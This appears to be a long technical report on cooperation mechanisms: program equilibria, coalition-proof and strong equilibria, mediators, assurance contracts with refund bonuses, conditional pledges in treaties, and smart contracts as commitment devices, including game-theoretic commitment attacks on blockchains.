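In the running example with three or more players, unanimity programs make full cooperation a strong equilibrium. Suppose a group of s players switches programs. If all of them still cooperate, nobody can get more than n. If any of them defects, every player outside the group defects too, so the deviators can benefit only from each other's contributions.

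Say that j of the s deviators cooperate. Each deviator gets j from the cooperators, and the s − j who defect get another 2, so the average is

j + 2(s − j)/s = 2 + j(s − 2)/s.

If s players deviate together and s is at least 2, their average payoff is highest when they all cooperate, which gives each of them s. A single deviator gets at most 2. The average is therefore at most the larger of s and 2, which is below n unless everyone deviates, when it is at most n. In a group of five, four players who deviate together average at most 4 instead of 5. Because the limit applies to the average, payments among the deviators can't make them all better off.

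Universal defection is also a program equilibrium, but it is not stable if all players can deviate together. If they all switch to unanimity programs, each player's payoff rises from 2 to n.

### Two pirates who don't need the third

If all three pirates cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces, and programs that compare each other's code can protect this outcome against any single deviator. But under the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues chose, if pirates 1 and 2 both defect, they get 14 each and pirate 3 gets nothing, whatever he does.

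The other two pairs can't do this:

| Pair that deviates | Response of the third pirate | What the pair can then get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | anything | 14 each |
| 1 and 3 | defect | 9 each, or 14 for one and nothing for the other |
| 2 and 3 | defect | 9 each, or 14 for one and nothing for the other |

In the last two rows, the pair's combined payoff is never above 18. Each member would need more than 10 to gain, so they can't succeed even by taking turns. The three pirates can't all gain together, because no outcome yields more than 30 pieces in total.

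The deviation by pirates 1 and 2 is self-enforcing, since 14 is the highest payoff in the game and neither could gain by betraying the other. Full cooperation is therefore neither strong nor coalition-proof, whichever programs the pirates use. No group can gain by deviating from the outcome in which pirates 1 and 2 defect, because those two already get the highest payoff and pirate 3 can't improve his alone. Pirate 3 could afford to bribe them to cooperate, since cooperation yields 30 pieces and their joint defection only 28, but he would need a way to make the promise binding.

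### What outsiders must be able to do

An agreement can survive joint deviations if, for every group that might deviate, the players outside it have a joint response that leaves at least one member of the group no better off, whatever the group does. If the group includes everyone, there are no outsiders, so the condition is that no other outcome is better for all the players. Outcomes that meet these conditions form the β-core, another of Aumann's concepts. For groups of one, the condition is that each player gets at least her minimax payoff.

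Tennenholtz's program needs only a longer table to sustain such outcomes. Instead of one punishment for each player, the table lists a response to each possible group of deviators. If a group switches programs, the remaining programs' texts still match each other, so those programs all detect the same mismatches and use the same entry. The table grows from n² entries to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is from nine to 12 for three players and from 400 to about 10.5 million for 20. Games like the running example don't need the full table, since the response to any group is to defect.

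Conversely, programs that only compare texts can't sustain any outcome outside the β-core as a strong equilibrium. They react identically to all unfamiliar texts, so a group can submit new programs that play its best reply to that reaction.

In some games, no outcome is stable against joint deviations. Suppose three players vote on how to divide 12 units. Each names a division, and a division takes effect if at least two players name it. If no two players agree, nobody gets anything. Under any division, some two players receive at most 8 units between them, so they can both get more by agreeing to split all 12 and leave the third with nothing. If each player would get 4, for instance, two of them can take 6 each. The third player's vote doesn't affect the result, so no program that player submits can stop them.

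Whether an outcome qualifies can also depend on which players can base their choices on the same coin toss. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which three players choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win 1 each and player 3 loses 2. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose 1 each and player 3 wins 2. If the players can only toss separate coins, players 1 and 2 can't make all three match more than a quarter of the time, so player 3 can secure 1 on average, which leaves the other two with −½ each. But player 3's best fixed strategy is to toss a coin, and players 1 and 2 can then get 0 each by both choosing heads. No agreement can give player 3 at least 1 and the other two at least 0 each.

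If players 1 and 2 share a coin that player 3 can't see, they can both follow it while player 3 tosses her own. Everyone then gets 0 on average, and Moreno and Wooders show that no group can improve on this.

Programs that analyse the deviators' code could do better than a fixed response. If players 1 and 2 switched to heads, player 3's program could detect this and choose tails. Without a hidden coin, the pair could then get no more than −½ each, so an agreement to toss separate coins would hold. The α-core is the set of outcomes that remain stable when outsiders can tailor their response to the group's actions. It includes the β-core and can be larger.

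### Deviators who bind one another

The coalition-proof test makes most sense when players can talk but can't make binding agreements, as Moreno and Wooders assume. In a program game, however, deviators can write programs that read each other, so they can bind one another just as the original group can.

Universal defection in the running example is coalition-proof without programs, because anyone who joins a plan to cooperate would gain by breaking it. Once players can submit programs, three of the five can use quorum programs that each require two others. These three get 3 each, and the two remaining defectors get 5 each. If one of the three breaks away, the quorum fails and she gets at most 2. No two of them can gain by leaving together either, so their deviation is self-enforcing and universal defection fails both tests.

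Programs thus bring the two tests closer together but don't make them identical, because outsiders can also write programs that tempt a deviator to betray her partner. The majority game provides an example, which is original to this report. Suppose all three players submit a program that names the equal split if at most one other player's text differs from its own. If both differ, it names a division that gives 11 to the lower-numbered of those two players, nothing to the higher-numbered one and 1 to the program's owner.

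Players 2 and 3 can still switch and take 6 each, so the equal split isn't a strong equilibrium. But player 1's program then votes to give 11 to player 2, who can collect it by changing her own vote. Player 3's program may detect the change, but it can't outvote the other two. A different division between players 2 and 3 wouldn't help, because player 3 joins only if she gets more than 4, which leaves player 2 with less than 8, and she would still prefer 11. The other pairs have the same problem, so none of their deviations is self-enforcing. A single deviator can't change the result, and the three players can't all get more than 4. The equal split is therefore coalition-proof.

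Whether that protects the agreement in practice depends on timing. If players 2 and 3 submit their programs simultaneously, player 3 must worry that player 2 will accept the offer. If they can first irrevocably commit to their programs, player 2 can no longer accept the offer, and the strong test applies.

### Defecting together within a quorum

Quorum programs with slack are not an equilibrium even when only one player deviates, because that player can defect without ending cooperation. A player gains less by defecting in a group than by defecting alone, because she also loses the other defectors' contributions.

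Suppose each cooperator still provides 1 to everyone, but defecting is worth k to the defector instead of 2, with k between 1 and n. If s players defect together and the quorum is still met, each defector receives n − s from the remaining cooperators plus k for defecting, which is k − s more than under full cooperation.

In the running example, where k = 2, a lone defector gains 1, two who defect together gain nothing, and three lose 1 each. If k is 5 and 20 players use programs that require 16 other cooperators, three players can defect without ending cooperation. They gain 2 each, while the other 17 lose 3 each. Any one of the three would have gained 4 by defecting alone.

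Free riding can therefore spread further when players defect one at a time than when they plan to defect together. Once two players have defected, a third still gains 4 by joining them, because her alternative is to remain as the eighteenth cooperator. She also lowers the first two defectors' payoffs by 1 each.

A quorum without slack can be a strong equilibrium even if some players free ride. In the earlier group of five with one free rider and four cooperators who each require three others, the free rider already gets 6, the highest payoff in the game, so she won't join any deviation. If some cooperators leave, the quorum fails and those who left average at most the 4 they already get, so they can't all gain.

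By the same reasoning, an equilibrium among four or more players can include at most two free riders if it is protected against joint deviation. With three free riders in a group of 20, the free riders get 17 + 2 = 19 each and the cooperators get 17, so everyone gains if the whole group switches to unanimity programs and gets 20 each. With two free riders, each free rider already gets 20. If one of them starts to cooperate, she gives up 2 and provides only 1 to each of the two, so they can't both gain.

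### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator, a trusted party that offers to act for the players, can also protect them against groups that deviate together. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the strong mediated equilibrium, in which everyone delegates to the mediator and no group can gain by acting for itself.

In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues define a mediator as having a joint plan, possibly a random one, for every set of players who might delegate. The players can read the plans before deciding whether to delegate. In the running example, the mediator would cooperate for everyone if all n players delegated and otherwise defect for those who did. A deviating group then faces the same response as it would from unanimity programs, so delegating is a strong equilibrium.

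In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz assume that the mediator can't change the game, force anyone to delegate, collect payments or take away a player's options. It can influence players who don't delegate only through the actions it chooses for those who do.

A mediator acts for several players at once, so it can randomise for them jointly, which Tennenholtz's programs can't do. Davis and colleagues give an example that resembles a volunteer's dilemma. In the ten-player version, each player has a job to run on one of two machines. The fast machine causes no delay for up to nine jobs, but delays every job by 1 if all ten use it. The slow machine always causes a delay of 1.1. The fast machine is better for each player whatever the others do, so all ten use it and each job is delayed by 1.

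The mediator instead picks one player at random for the slow machine, which lowers the average delay to 0.11. If anyone refuses to delegate, it sends everyone else to the fast machine. A player who refuses alone then waits at least 1. Two players who refuse together can send one of their jobs to the slow machine, but they still wait 0.55 on average. A larger group can spread the slow machine's delay over more players, but only all ten together can get the average down to 0.11.

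*Game-Theoretic Recommendations* reports results for symmetric games, in which the players are interchangeable. If the game is also balanced, which roughly means that some division of the total payoff leaves no group able to secure more for itself, a strong mediated equilibrium exists and achieves the highest total. Without balance, a mediator can still protect the highest total against groups of up to k players if k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides n, the number of players. A mediator can therefore always protect against pairs if n is even, and against groups of up to three if n is a multiple of six. Tennenholtz gives the example of Israel's parliament, which has 120 members, or 5!, so a mediator could protect against groups of up to five. If k! doesn't divide n, the result depends on the game.

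Mediators do less well when the players differ. Davis and colleagues find that with two jobs of unequal size and delays proportional to load, the best outcome a mediator can sustain may be about 21% worse than the optimum, even if players can only deviate alone.

A mediator can respond more precisely if it observes what the deviators do as well as who they are. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares mediators with different information and identifies a class of them that makes fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups. Their later paper describes the result for "minimally fair" games, where everyone has the same options and players who choose the same action get the same payoff. In these games, a fully informed mediator can sustain the outcome that gives the worst-off player as much as possible.

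Such a result is possible because the mediator can respond to a group's deviation by making all the remaining players copy the same deviator. Players who choose the same action get the same payoff, so each remaining player gets what that deviator gets, and nobody ends up worse off than the worst-off deviator. But no outcome gives the worst-off player more than the original agreement did, so at least one deviator doesn't gain. In the commons game, the best equal agreement is for each player to take 2 and earn 12. If two players each raise their take to 2.5, the third copies them and each player earns 11.25.

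The running example and the commons game are minimally fair. The pirates game isn't, because three pirates who all defect get 14, 14 and 0. The majority game isn't either, because players who all name the same division can receive different shares. No mediator can protect full cooperation among the pirates or the equal split in the majority game from a joint deviation, because the excluded player in each game has no action that would help.

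A mediator also removes the problem of matching texts, because all the players are offered the same plan and only have to accept it. However, they have to trust the mediator to follow that plan. With programs, no third party acts for the players, but each player must be able to trust that the code she reads is the code that runs.

### Measuring how tempting a joint deviation is

When no agreement is safe from every group, the players might settle for the one that is least tempting to leave. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) measure a group's temptation by its members' average gain from a joint deviation, counting losses as negative gains. They look for an outcome, possibly chosen with a shared random device, that makes the largest such average across all groups and joint deviations as small as possible. They prove that a three-player game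 can lack a coalition-proof equilibrium even when the players can randomise jointly, but an outcome that minimises the largest average gain always exists.

In the majority game, this measure selects the equal split. Any two players can take all 12 units, or 6 each on average, and in every agreement some pair averages at most 4 each. The largest average gain from deviating is therefore at least 2, and under the equal split it is exactly 2.

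The measure also gives a rough idea of how much programs help in the running example. Liu and colleagues hold the outsiders' actions fixed when a group deviates, as in a game without programs. If each of five players cooperates with probability p, one player gains p by always defecting, while all five together gain 3(1 − p) each by always cooperating. These gains are equal at p = ¾, so the largest average gain is at least 0.75 for any p. It is zero with unanimity programs and full cooperation.

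A group's average gain can be positive even if one member loses, and Liu and colleagues assume that the others can compensate her. Without such payments, the natural measure is the gain of the member who benefits least, as in Aumann's test. Liu and colleagues show that minimising this measure is NP-hard, even approximately and even in small games, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

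Minimising the average is also NP-hard in general, even if only single players can deviate. The difficulty depends on how the players affect one another. Liu and colleagues link two players in a network whenever both influence the same person's payoff. Their algorithm is fast if the network is close to a tree, and they prove under a standard assumption that the running time must grow exponentially as networks become less tree-like. In a public goods game everyone influences everyone, so every pair is linked, which is the worst case. Symmetry makes the running example easy to solve by hand, but a large group whose members differ in what they contribute and value may have no practical way to check which of its subgroups could profit by deviating.

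## Assurance contracts and conditional pledges

People who can't read each other's code already make commitments that depend on what others do. On crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, donors promise money to a project but pay only if the promises reach a target. Economists call this arrangement an assurance contract. It has three steps:

1. An organiser announces a threshold and a deadline, and people pledge.
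2. If the pledges reach the threshold in time, they become binding and the organiser produces the good.
3. If they fall short, the organiser refunds everyone.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. Anyone who works on the dike while the others stay at home wastes effort worth 100. If the town builds it, each helper gets 900, but someone who stayed at home gets 950. A mayor who promises to start work only if enough people turn up removes the risk of wasted effort, but someone who stays at home while the dike is built still gets 50 more. If the mayor requires everyone to turn up, no one gains by free riding, because a single absence leaves the town without a dike.

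### Why a refund isn't always enough

Suppose ten people each value a good at 15 and it costs 100. Each can pledge any amount. If they all pledge 10, each gains 5. Nobody wants to pledge less, because then the group would lose the good, and nobody wants to pledge more, because 100 is already enough. But nobody pledging is also an equilibrium, since one person acting alone would have to pledge 100 for a good she values at 15.

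*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) describes the successful and failed equilibria in general. In a successful equilibrium, the pledges add up to exactly the cost and nobody pledges more than the good is worth to her. In a failed one, the shortfall is so large that no single person gains by filling it. When the good is worth more than it costs, the successful equilibria are also strong, meaning that no group of donors can gain by changing their pledges together.

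Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible players would avoid the equilibria in which the good goes unfunded. Suppose two people each value a streetlight at 0.6, and it costs 1. Neither has any reason to pledge more than 0.6, so each knows that the other will leave at least 0.4 unpaid and that a pledge below 0.4 cannot secure the light. If both pledge at least 0.4, neither has to pay more than 0.6 to complete the total. They prove that, for any number of people, a good worth more than it costs is funded in every equilibrium that survives this kind of reasoning and allows for small mistakes in the others' pledges.

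The result assumes that each person knows what the good is worth to the others, although a little uncertainty doesn't change much. It also depends on the good being all or nothing. Suppose two people each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. The second light is worth 1.4 to them together and adds 1.3 to the cost, so they should buy both. But if their pledges total 2.3, at least one of them is paying 1.15 or more. That person can cut her pledge by 1 and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to her. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting pledges for one light at a time.

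Real campaigns often fail by a wide margin. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) reports that by October 2018 only 36% of the roughly 420,000 projects launched on Kickstarter had reached their targets. Of those that failed, 21% had raised nothing and another 63% had raised no more than a fifth of their target. Some of these projects presumably weren't worth funding, so the figures don't show how many good projects failed for lack of coordination.

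### Paying people whose contract fails

Under Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, each signer pays a fixed price if enough people sign and otherwise receives a bonus from the organiser. This bonus removes the equilibrium in which too few people sign.

Take the ten people who value the good at 15, with a price of 10 and a bonus of 1. One person's payoff depends on how many of the other nine sign:

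| Others who sign | Ten needed: sign | Ten needed: don't sign | Eight needed: sign | Eight needed: don't sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

If all ten must sign, each person does best by signing, whatever the others do. So everyone signs, the organiser collects 100, and nobody receives a bonus. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, where a promise to repay depositors prevents the bank runs that would make the insurer pay.

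If eight of ten signatures are enough, a person who expects eight others to sign prefers to get the good for free. In some equilibria, exactly eight people sign and the group still gets the good. But there are 45 possible groups of eight, and everyone would rather be one of the two who stay out. If they can't agree on who stays out, they may end up in another equilibrium, where each person signs with a probability of about 69%. By this report's own calculation, the contract then succeeds only about 37% of the time. Tabarrok sets this case aside because an organiser who wants to maximise profit would require all ten signatures. With that rule, however, nobody gets the good if even one person forgets to sign.

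If the organiser can exclude people who don't sign, for example from crossing a bridge, signing is always best, whatever the threshold. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) presents the contract as a solution to the public goods problem, using a good worth $100 to each person and a price of $80. But it assumes that a person who doesn't donate gets nothing, which for a good open to everyone is true only if her donation is decisive.

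The contract also works less well when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the good. Tabarrok finds that if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the organiser does best by requiring about half the group to sign, and that the contract then succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

Tabarrok's formula makes the organiser's expected profit in this case proportional to the square root of the group's size, at about 0.2√N for N people, although he describes it as proportional to the size itself. A group of 100 yields a profit of about 2 from a good worth 50 to them, and a group of 10,000 yields about 20 from a good worth 5,000. The profit grows slowly because it comes entirely from the chance that exactly the required number sign, which makes every signature decisive, and that chance shrinks as the group grows. *Scaling laws for dominant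 assurance contracts* expresses doubt for this reason that such contracts can raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. It adds that advanced AI systems might find this easier if they could predict each other's preferences better and read each other's code.

### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, extended the idea to pledges of any size, with bonuses proportional to the amount pledged. In the first experiment, which Cason and Zubrickas (2017) describe in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, people pledged simultaneously and the bonus was 25%, 50% or 75%. Bonuses could increase the success rate, but very high ones reduced it. This fits the theory, because a large enough bonus makes failure more attractive than success. For example, if a project costs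 300 and is worth 340 to the group, success leaves them 40 to share, but with a 20% bonus they could earn almost 60 by pledging just under 300 in total.

In their 2019 experiment, Cason and Zubrickas let people add to their pledges over time. When several projects competed for money, bonuses raised the success rate from 30% to 60%.

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten students two projects at a time, each with a target of 300. Each student had a private value for each project, drawn at random between 20 and 100, so a project was worth 600 to the group on average. Students had two minutes to pledge, could see the others' pledges, and could add to their own but not withdraw them.

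| Bonus after a failed campaign | Campaigns | Success rate | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 43.5% | 86 | – |
| 20% of all pledges | 220 | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 230 | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both kinds of bonus significantly increased the success rate, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The results aren't fully independent of those from the 2019 experiment, because they include data from some of the same groups.

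Early pledges mattered, although in the standard theory timing makes no difference because people get their money back if a campaign fails. Among campaigns without bonuses, the successful ones had raised an average of 209 after one minute, and the failed ones 129. Cason and colleagues attribute this to people who give only if they see others giving. They cite a review of public goods experiments that classified 62% of participants as conditional cooperators.

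When the bonus covered all pledges, people tended to wait. Most campaigns reached a point where one person could gain by paying the whole remaining amount, but typically with only ten seconds left. The early bonus moved this point to about the middle of the campaign and roughly covered its own cost. If the project cost the organiser 273 and the target was 300, the average surplus per campaign was 16.4 with the early bonus, 15.4 without any bonus, and 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges.

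Every project in that experiment was worth funding, so it couldn't show whether bonuses also draw money to bad projects. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) address this in *Signaling Quality*, where organisers know more about a project than investors do and choose whether to offer a bonus. A bonus is riskier for the organiser of a bad project, because investors are more likely to reject the project. In their experiment, organisers offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of those without.

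The evidence on refund bonuses still comes mainly from laboratories. No crowdfunding platform offered them in 2019, and Tabarrok cited laboratory experiments when he argued for them again in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

### Letting each person set her own condition

In an assurance contract, the organiser sets one threshold for everybody, whereas Reischmann and Oechssler's binary mechanism lets each person choose how many contributors she requires. In 2022, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos studied a version that allows contributions of different sizes, in which each player states how much she will give if the total reaches a certain level. Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe the players as interacting repeatedly and making two-step commitments that never fall when others give more. Oechssler and his co-authors also tested the model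 experimentally.

In the earlier four-player game, each player has 20 and every unit given returns 0.4 to everyone. Suppose each player promises to give 20 if the total reaches 80, and otherwise 10 if it reaches 40. The mechanism carries out the largest total consistent with the promises, so everyone gives 20 and ends with 32. If one player will give only 10, the others also give 10 under the second step of their promises, rather than nothing, and each player ends with 26. If she gives nothing, the others can't reach 40, so they also give nothing and everyone keeps 20.

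No player can do better than 32 by changing her promise alone. The promises are also safe, because a player who gives 10 always ends with at least 26, and a player who gives 20 always ends with at least 32. If each player's only promise had been to give 20 when the total reached 80, one partial contributor would have ended all cooperation.

Bagnoli and Lipman had considered a similar approach for streetlights, in which each person pledges a separate amount for each possible number of lights. They conjectured that it would lead to efficient outcomes but preferred collecting money in rounds because that looks more like ordinary fundraising.

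### A health fund and a climate treaty

Governments also make conditional pledges. In 2003, the United States passed a law that limited its contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to 33% of the total from all donors. The US could therefore give at most about one dollar for every two from others. In 2004 it held back part of its contribution because the other donors hadn't given enough.

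Each dollar from another donor could bring in another 50 cents. That reduces the incentive to free-ride but may not remove it, since in the four-player game a unit had to bring in 1.5 more units for the giver to break even. The law also set only a maximum, so Congress still had to approve the money, and other donors couldn't force it to.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, could enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36% of those emissions, announced in 2001 that it wouldn't ratify. Ratifications by countries other than Russia covered only about 44%, so Russia, with 17%, was decisive, like a player in a quorum that has no members to spare. Russia ratified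 in November 2004, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

The Kyoto Protocol's ratification threshold protected countries from being bound while too few others were. But it still allowed the largest emitter to stay out, and it counted ratifications regardless of how much each country had to cut its emissions. Russia's target let it emit as much as it had in 1990, and its emissions had already fallen far below that level. The treaty also had no effective way to hold members to their commitments. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing and faced no penalty.

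A treaty could instead have every country match the lowest commitment among the others. Gudmundsson and Hougaard point out that research on climate negotiations has found support for such uniform commitments.

### What pledges can respond to

These devices differ from a program game in what they respond to, who enforces them, and what people know before they are bound:

| Device | Responds to | Enforced by | When commitments bind |
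|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | Number or total value of pledges | Organiser or platform, backed by courts | After the total is known |
| Conditional contribution mechanism | Others' stated conditions and amounts | Whoever runs the mechanism | When players submit their statements |
| US pledge to the Global Fund | Total given by other donors | US law and Congress | After others have given |
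| Kyoto Protocol | Number and emissions of ratifying countries | Mainly the member countries | After enough countries have ratified |
| Program game | Complete text of the other programs | The program itself, which the model assumes will run | When players submit their programs |

An assurance contract treats everyone who hasn't pledged the same way, whether they forgot, can't afford to pay or are waiting for others to cover the cost. A program that reads the other players' code could treat them differently if that code revealed the reason.

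When commitments are visible but nobody can enforce a conditional promise, people can still proceed in small steps. Geffner and colleagues compare their capped promises of payment to disarmament negotiations, where each side disarms gradually because giving up too many weapons at once would leave it open to attack.

Programs can also make harsher threats than assurance contracts. Tabarrok's organiser can't penalise people who don't sign, so the worst they face is going without the good. In the three-player commons game, an assurance contract could limit each player to taking 2, for a payoff of 12 each, if all three sign. If one refuses, they play the ordinary game, where each earns 9. Programs could instead hold the refusing player's payoff to 0. The contract is a weaker deterrent, but it rules out some of the unfair agreements that programs can sustain, because nobody would sign a contract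 that left her with less than 9.

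## Smart contracts as commitment devices

An assurance contract needs an organiser to hold the money and courts to make her return it. A smart contract can replace both. It is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together without a central operator. People send deposits to the program, and it pays them out as its code prescribes. Anyone can read the code and see what the program holds, and its author can't alter the code once it is posted.

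### From deposit to refund

Gudmundsson and Hougaard sketch how a group could carry out reaction functions in this way. Each player posts her function and deposits the most she is willing to give, and a coordinating contract calculates how much each player pays. For example, in the earlier four-player game with 20 units each and a return of 0.4 per unit, all four players could promise to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down, up to their own deposits.

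1. Three players deposit 20 each, and the fourth deposits only 12.
2. The contract starts from these amounts and applies the promises repeatedly. The three larger contributions fall to 17, 15, 14, 13 and finally 12, where they stay.
3. The contract sends 48 units to the project and returns 8 to each of the first three players.

Everyone ends with 27.2. If the fourth player had deposited nothing, the other contributions would have fallen to zero after seven rounds, and the contract would have refunded everything. Gudmundsson and Hougaard think finding a consistent outcome is the main practical bottleneck. They expect simple repetition to find one when no player's function lowers that player's contribution as the others contribute more.

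### Which conditional programs can run

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) connects Tennenholtz's programs with Ethereum, a blockchain on which contracts can look at each other. The match is only partial:

| | Program game | Smart contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | All at once | One after another |
| What a program can read | Every other program | Contracts already on the chain |
| Running time | Unlimited in some models | Limited, and users pay for it |
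| Running another program | On any input | Only through the methods it offers |
| Random numbers | Private or shared | From a source that others can usually see |
| Actions | Anything in the game | Payments and records on the chain |

Quorum and matching rules are the easiest to implement, because a single contract can collect everyone's conditions and only needs to count or average. Comparing code is also feasible. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) point out in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* that a contract only has to check whether another contract is identical to some model, not whether it is equivalent. But identical code doesn't guarantee the same behavior, because two copies can store different settings, and a contract can hand its work to a second contract that its owner can replace.

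A smart contract can't run an open-ended search for proofs. A player could instead look for the proof on her own computer and have the contract check it, which takes far less computation. The contract would then cooperate only if somebody submitted a proof, and the code alone can't guarantee that anyone will.

Simulation has several problems. The random numbers that end a chain of simulations would have to come from a public source, such as a service that regularly publishes them. This suits the programs with shared randomness, provided the numbers appear after everyone has posted. The limit on computation also limits how deep the simulations can go, and cooperation might unravel from the deepest level. An Ethereum contract can also look up which account called it and how much computation it has left, so it might recognise a simulation and cooperate only within it.

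A contract whose data is public also can't base punishments on a secret coin flip. *Ekiden* (2018) describes a platform that encrypts the data its contracts store, so it could in principle keep the flip secret. Its contracts must still be deterministic and finish within a bounded time.

Many public goods are outside the blockchain. A contract can hold deposits from a fishing fleet, but someone has to report the catches. Suppose that players in the running example forfeit a deposit if a reporter, or oracle, reports that they defected, and that the oracle is wrong 10% of the time. A player gains 1 by defecting but raises her chance of losing the deposit from 10% to 90%, so the deposit must be more than 1.25 to deter her. With an error rate of 40%, the deposit must be more than 5 and cooperators would lose over 2 on average, while at 50% no deposit is large enough to deter defection.

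*Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies a related device for the n-player prisoner's dilemma. Players sign contracts before play, and these contracts don't transfer goods between them. The contracts are meant to make cooperation a strong equilibrium without lowering anyone's payoff in that equilibrium. With a perfect oracle, a forfeited deposit of just over 1 would achieve this in the running example.

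### Committing first

Players in a program game submit their programs simultaneously, so none of them can present the others with a finished commitment, but on a blockchain a player can. In the running example, each of the four players gets 4 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect. Suppose player 1 first posts a contract that always defects. The other three can still get 3 each by cooperating among themselves, which gives player 1 5. None of the three can profitably copy her, because the remaining two would then get only 2 each by cooperating, the same as if everyone defected, and would have no reason to cooperate. If the others had posted unanimity programs before player 1 posted her contract, she would have got 2.

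*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models this as a game tree in which posting a contract is a move. The contract removes some of its owner's later options, and the players who follow choose in the smaller tree. With one contract, this is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits before the others choose. With two, the first contract can depend on the second, so its owner can punish the follower for making a commitment the owner doesn't want. Posting first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always post a contract that restricts nothing.

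The harm comes from threats that would otherwise be empty. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, player 2 has a coin, and player 1 can threaten to destroy both players unless player 2 hands it over. Player 2 normally keeps the coin, since player 1 wouldn't carry out the threat. If player 1 can first post a contract that carries it out automatically, player 2 hands over the coin.

With three players, the order of commitment also determines whether a bystander can help. In another of their games, player 1 chooses who makes the final decision:

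| Outcome | Who chooses it | Player 1's ranking | Player 2's ranking | Player 3's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Player 3 | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| X | Player 3 | 4th | 4th | 2nd |
| Y | Player 2 | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Z | Player 2 | 1st | 3rd | 4th |

Without contracts, player 1 lets player 2 decide, and the result is Y. But if player 1 commits first, she can threaten to let player 3 decide unless player 2 commits to Z. Player 3 would choose X, which is player 2's worst outcome, so player 2 commits to Z. Player 3 can prevent this by committing, before player 1 does, to choose W if player 1 makes the threat. Player 2 prefers W to Z, so player 1 does better not to make the threat. If player 3 commits last, she can't prevent the threat, because by then she would rather choose X.

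*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) extends the attack to any number of sellers. A buyer values a good at 1 and loses a tenth of its value each time she moves on to the next seller. Competition normally leaves her with 0.9. But the first seller can commit to giving the good away if any other seller charges less than 1. The others then gain nothing by charging less, so they all charge 1, and the first seller collects the full value. The others earn nothing whether or not they charge 1, so the first seller might add small payments for those who do.

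The sellers in this model stand for the operators who take turns adding transactions to a blockchain. Landis and Schwartzbach believe the attack isn't feasible today, partly because the instructions available to contracts are too limited.

Some such attacks benefit most of the people they bind. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), users bid for space in the next block of transactions. One user's contract secures her a place for almost nothing and pushes the others into a lottery for the remaining places. All the users gain, at the expense of the operators who would have collected the bids. The attack works if the highest valuations of a place aren't too far above the middle ones.

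The operators who arrange transactions can also manipulate the order of commitments. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe how these operators can see other people's commitments, simulate the results and insert their own just before or after. They expect participants to compete to commit first, for example by flooding the network so that rival commitments don't arrive. In a contribution contract with a deadline, an operator could make the campaign fail by delaying one deposit.

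One remedy is for each player to post a cryptographic hash of her program and reveal the program only after everyone has posted a hash. This restores simultaneous choice, unless a player publicly commits to a program before the others post their hashes.

### When a game resists

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if allowing the players to commit, in any order, leaves the possible equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The simplest case is a game whose equilibrium is every player's favourite outcome. In other games, a player who uses commitment to attack another needs an outcome she prefers to the equilibrium and a threat that is worse for the victim than giving in.

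Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In the first, buyer and seller both leave deposits, and the contract automatically checks a digital item if the buyer disputes it. The seller can commit to sending a wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. If the item is worth 20 to the buyer, the price is 10 and the buyer's deposit is 5, she loses her deposit by complying but still gains 5, and she gains nothing if she refuses. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the attack makes sense only if the seller prefers to hurt the buyer when doing so costs the seller nothing, as Landis and Schwartzbach assume.

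The second contract sends disputes to a fallible oracle. A seller who forced a false dispute would risk losing it, so the attack is no longer profitable, and the contract is resilient regardless of who commits first.

A game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. Testing for resilience is easy with two players who see each other's moves, but NP-hard in general with more players. Organisers of large groups may therefore be unable to check a contract before using it.

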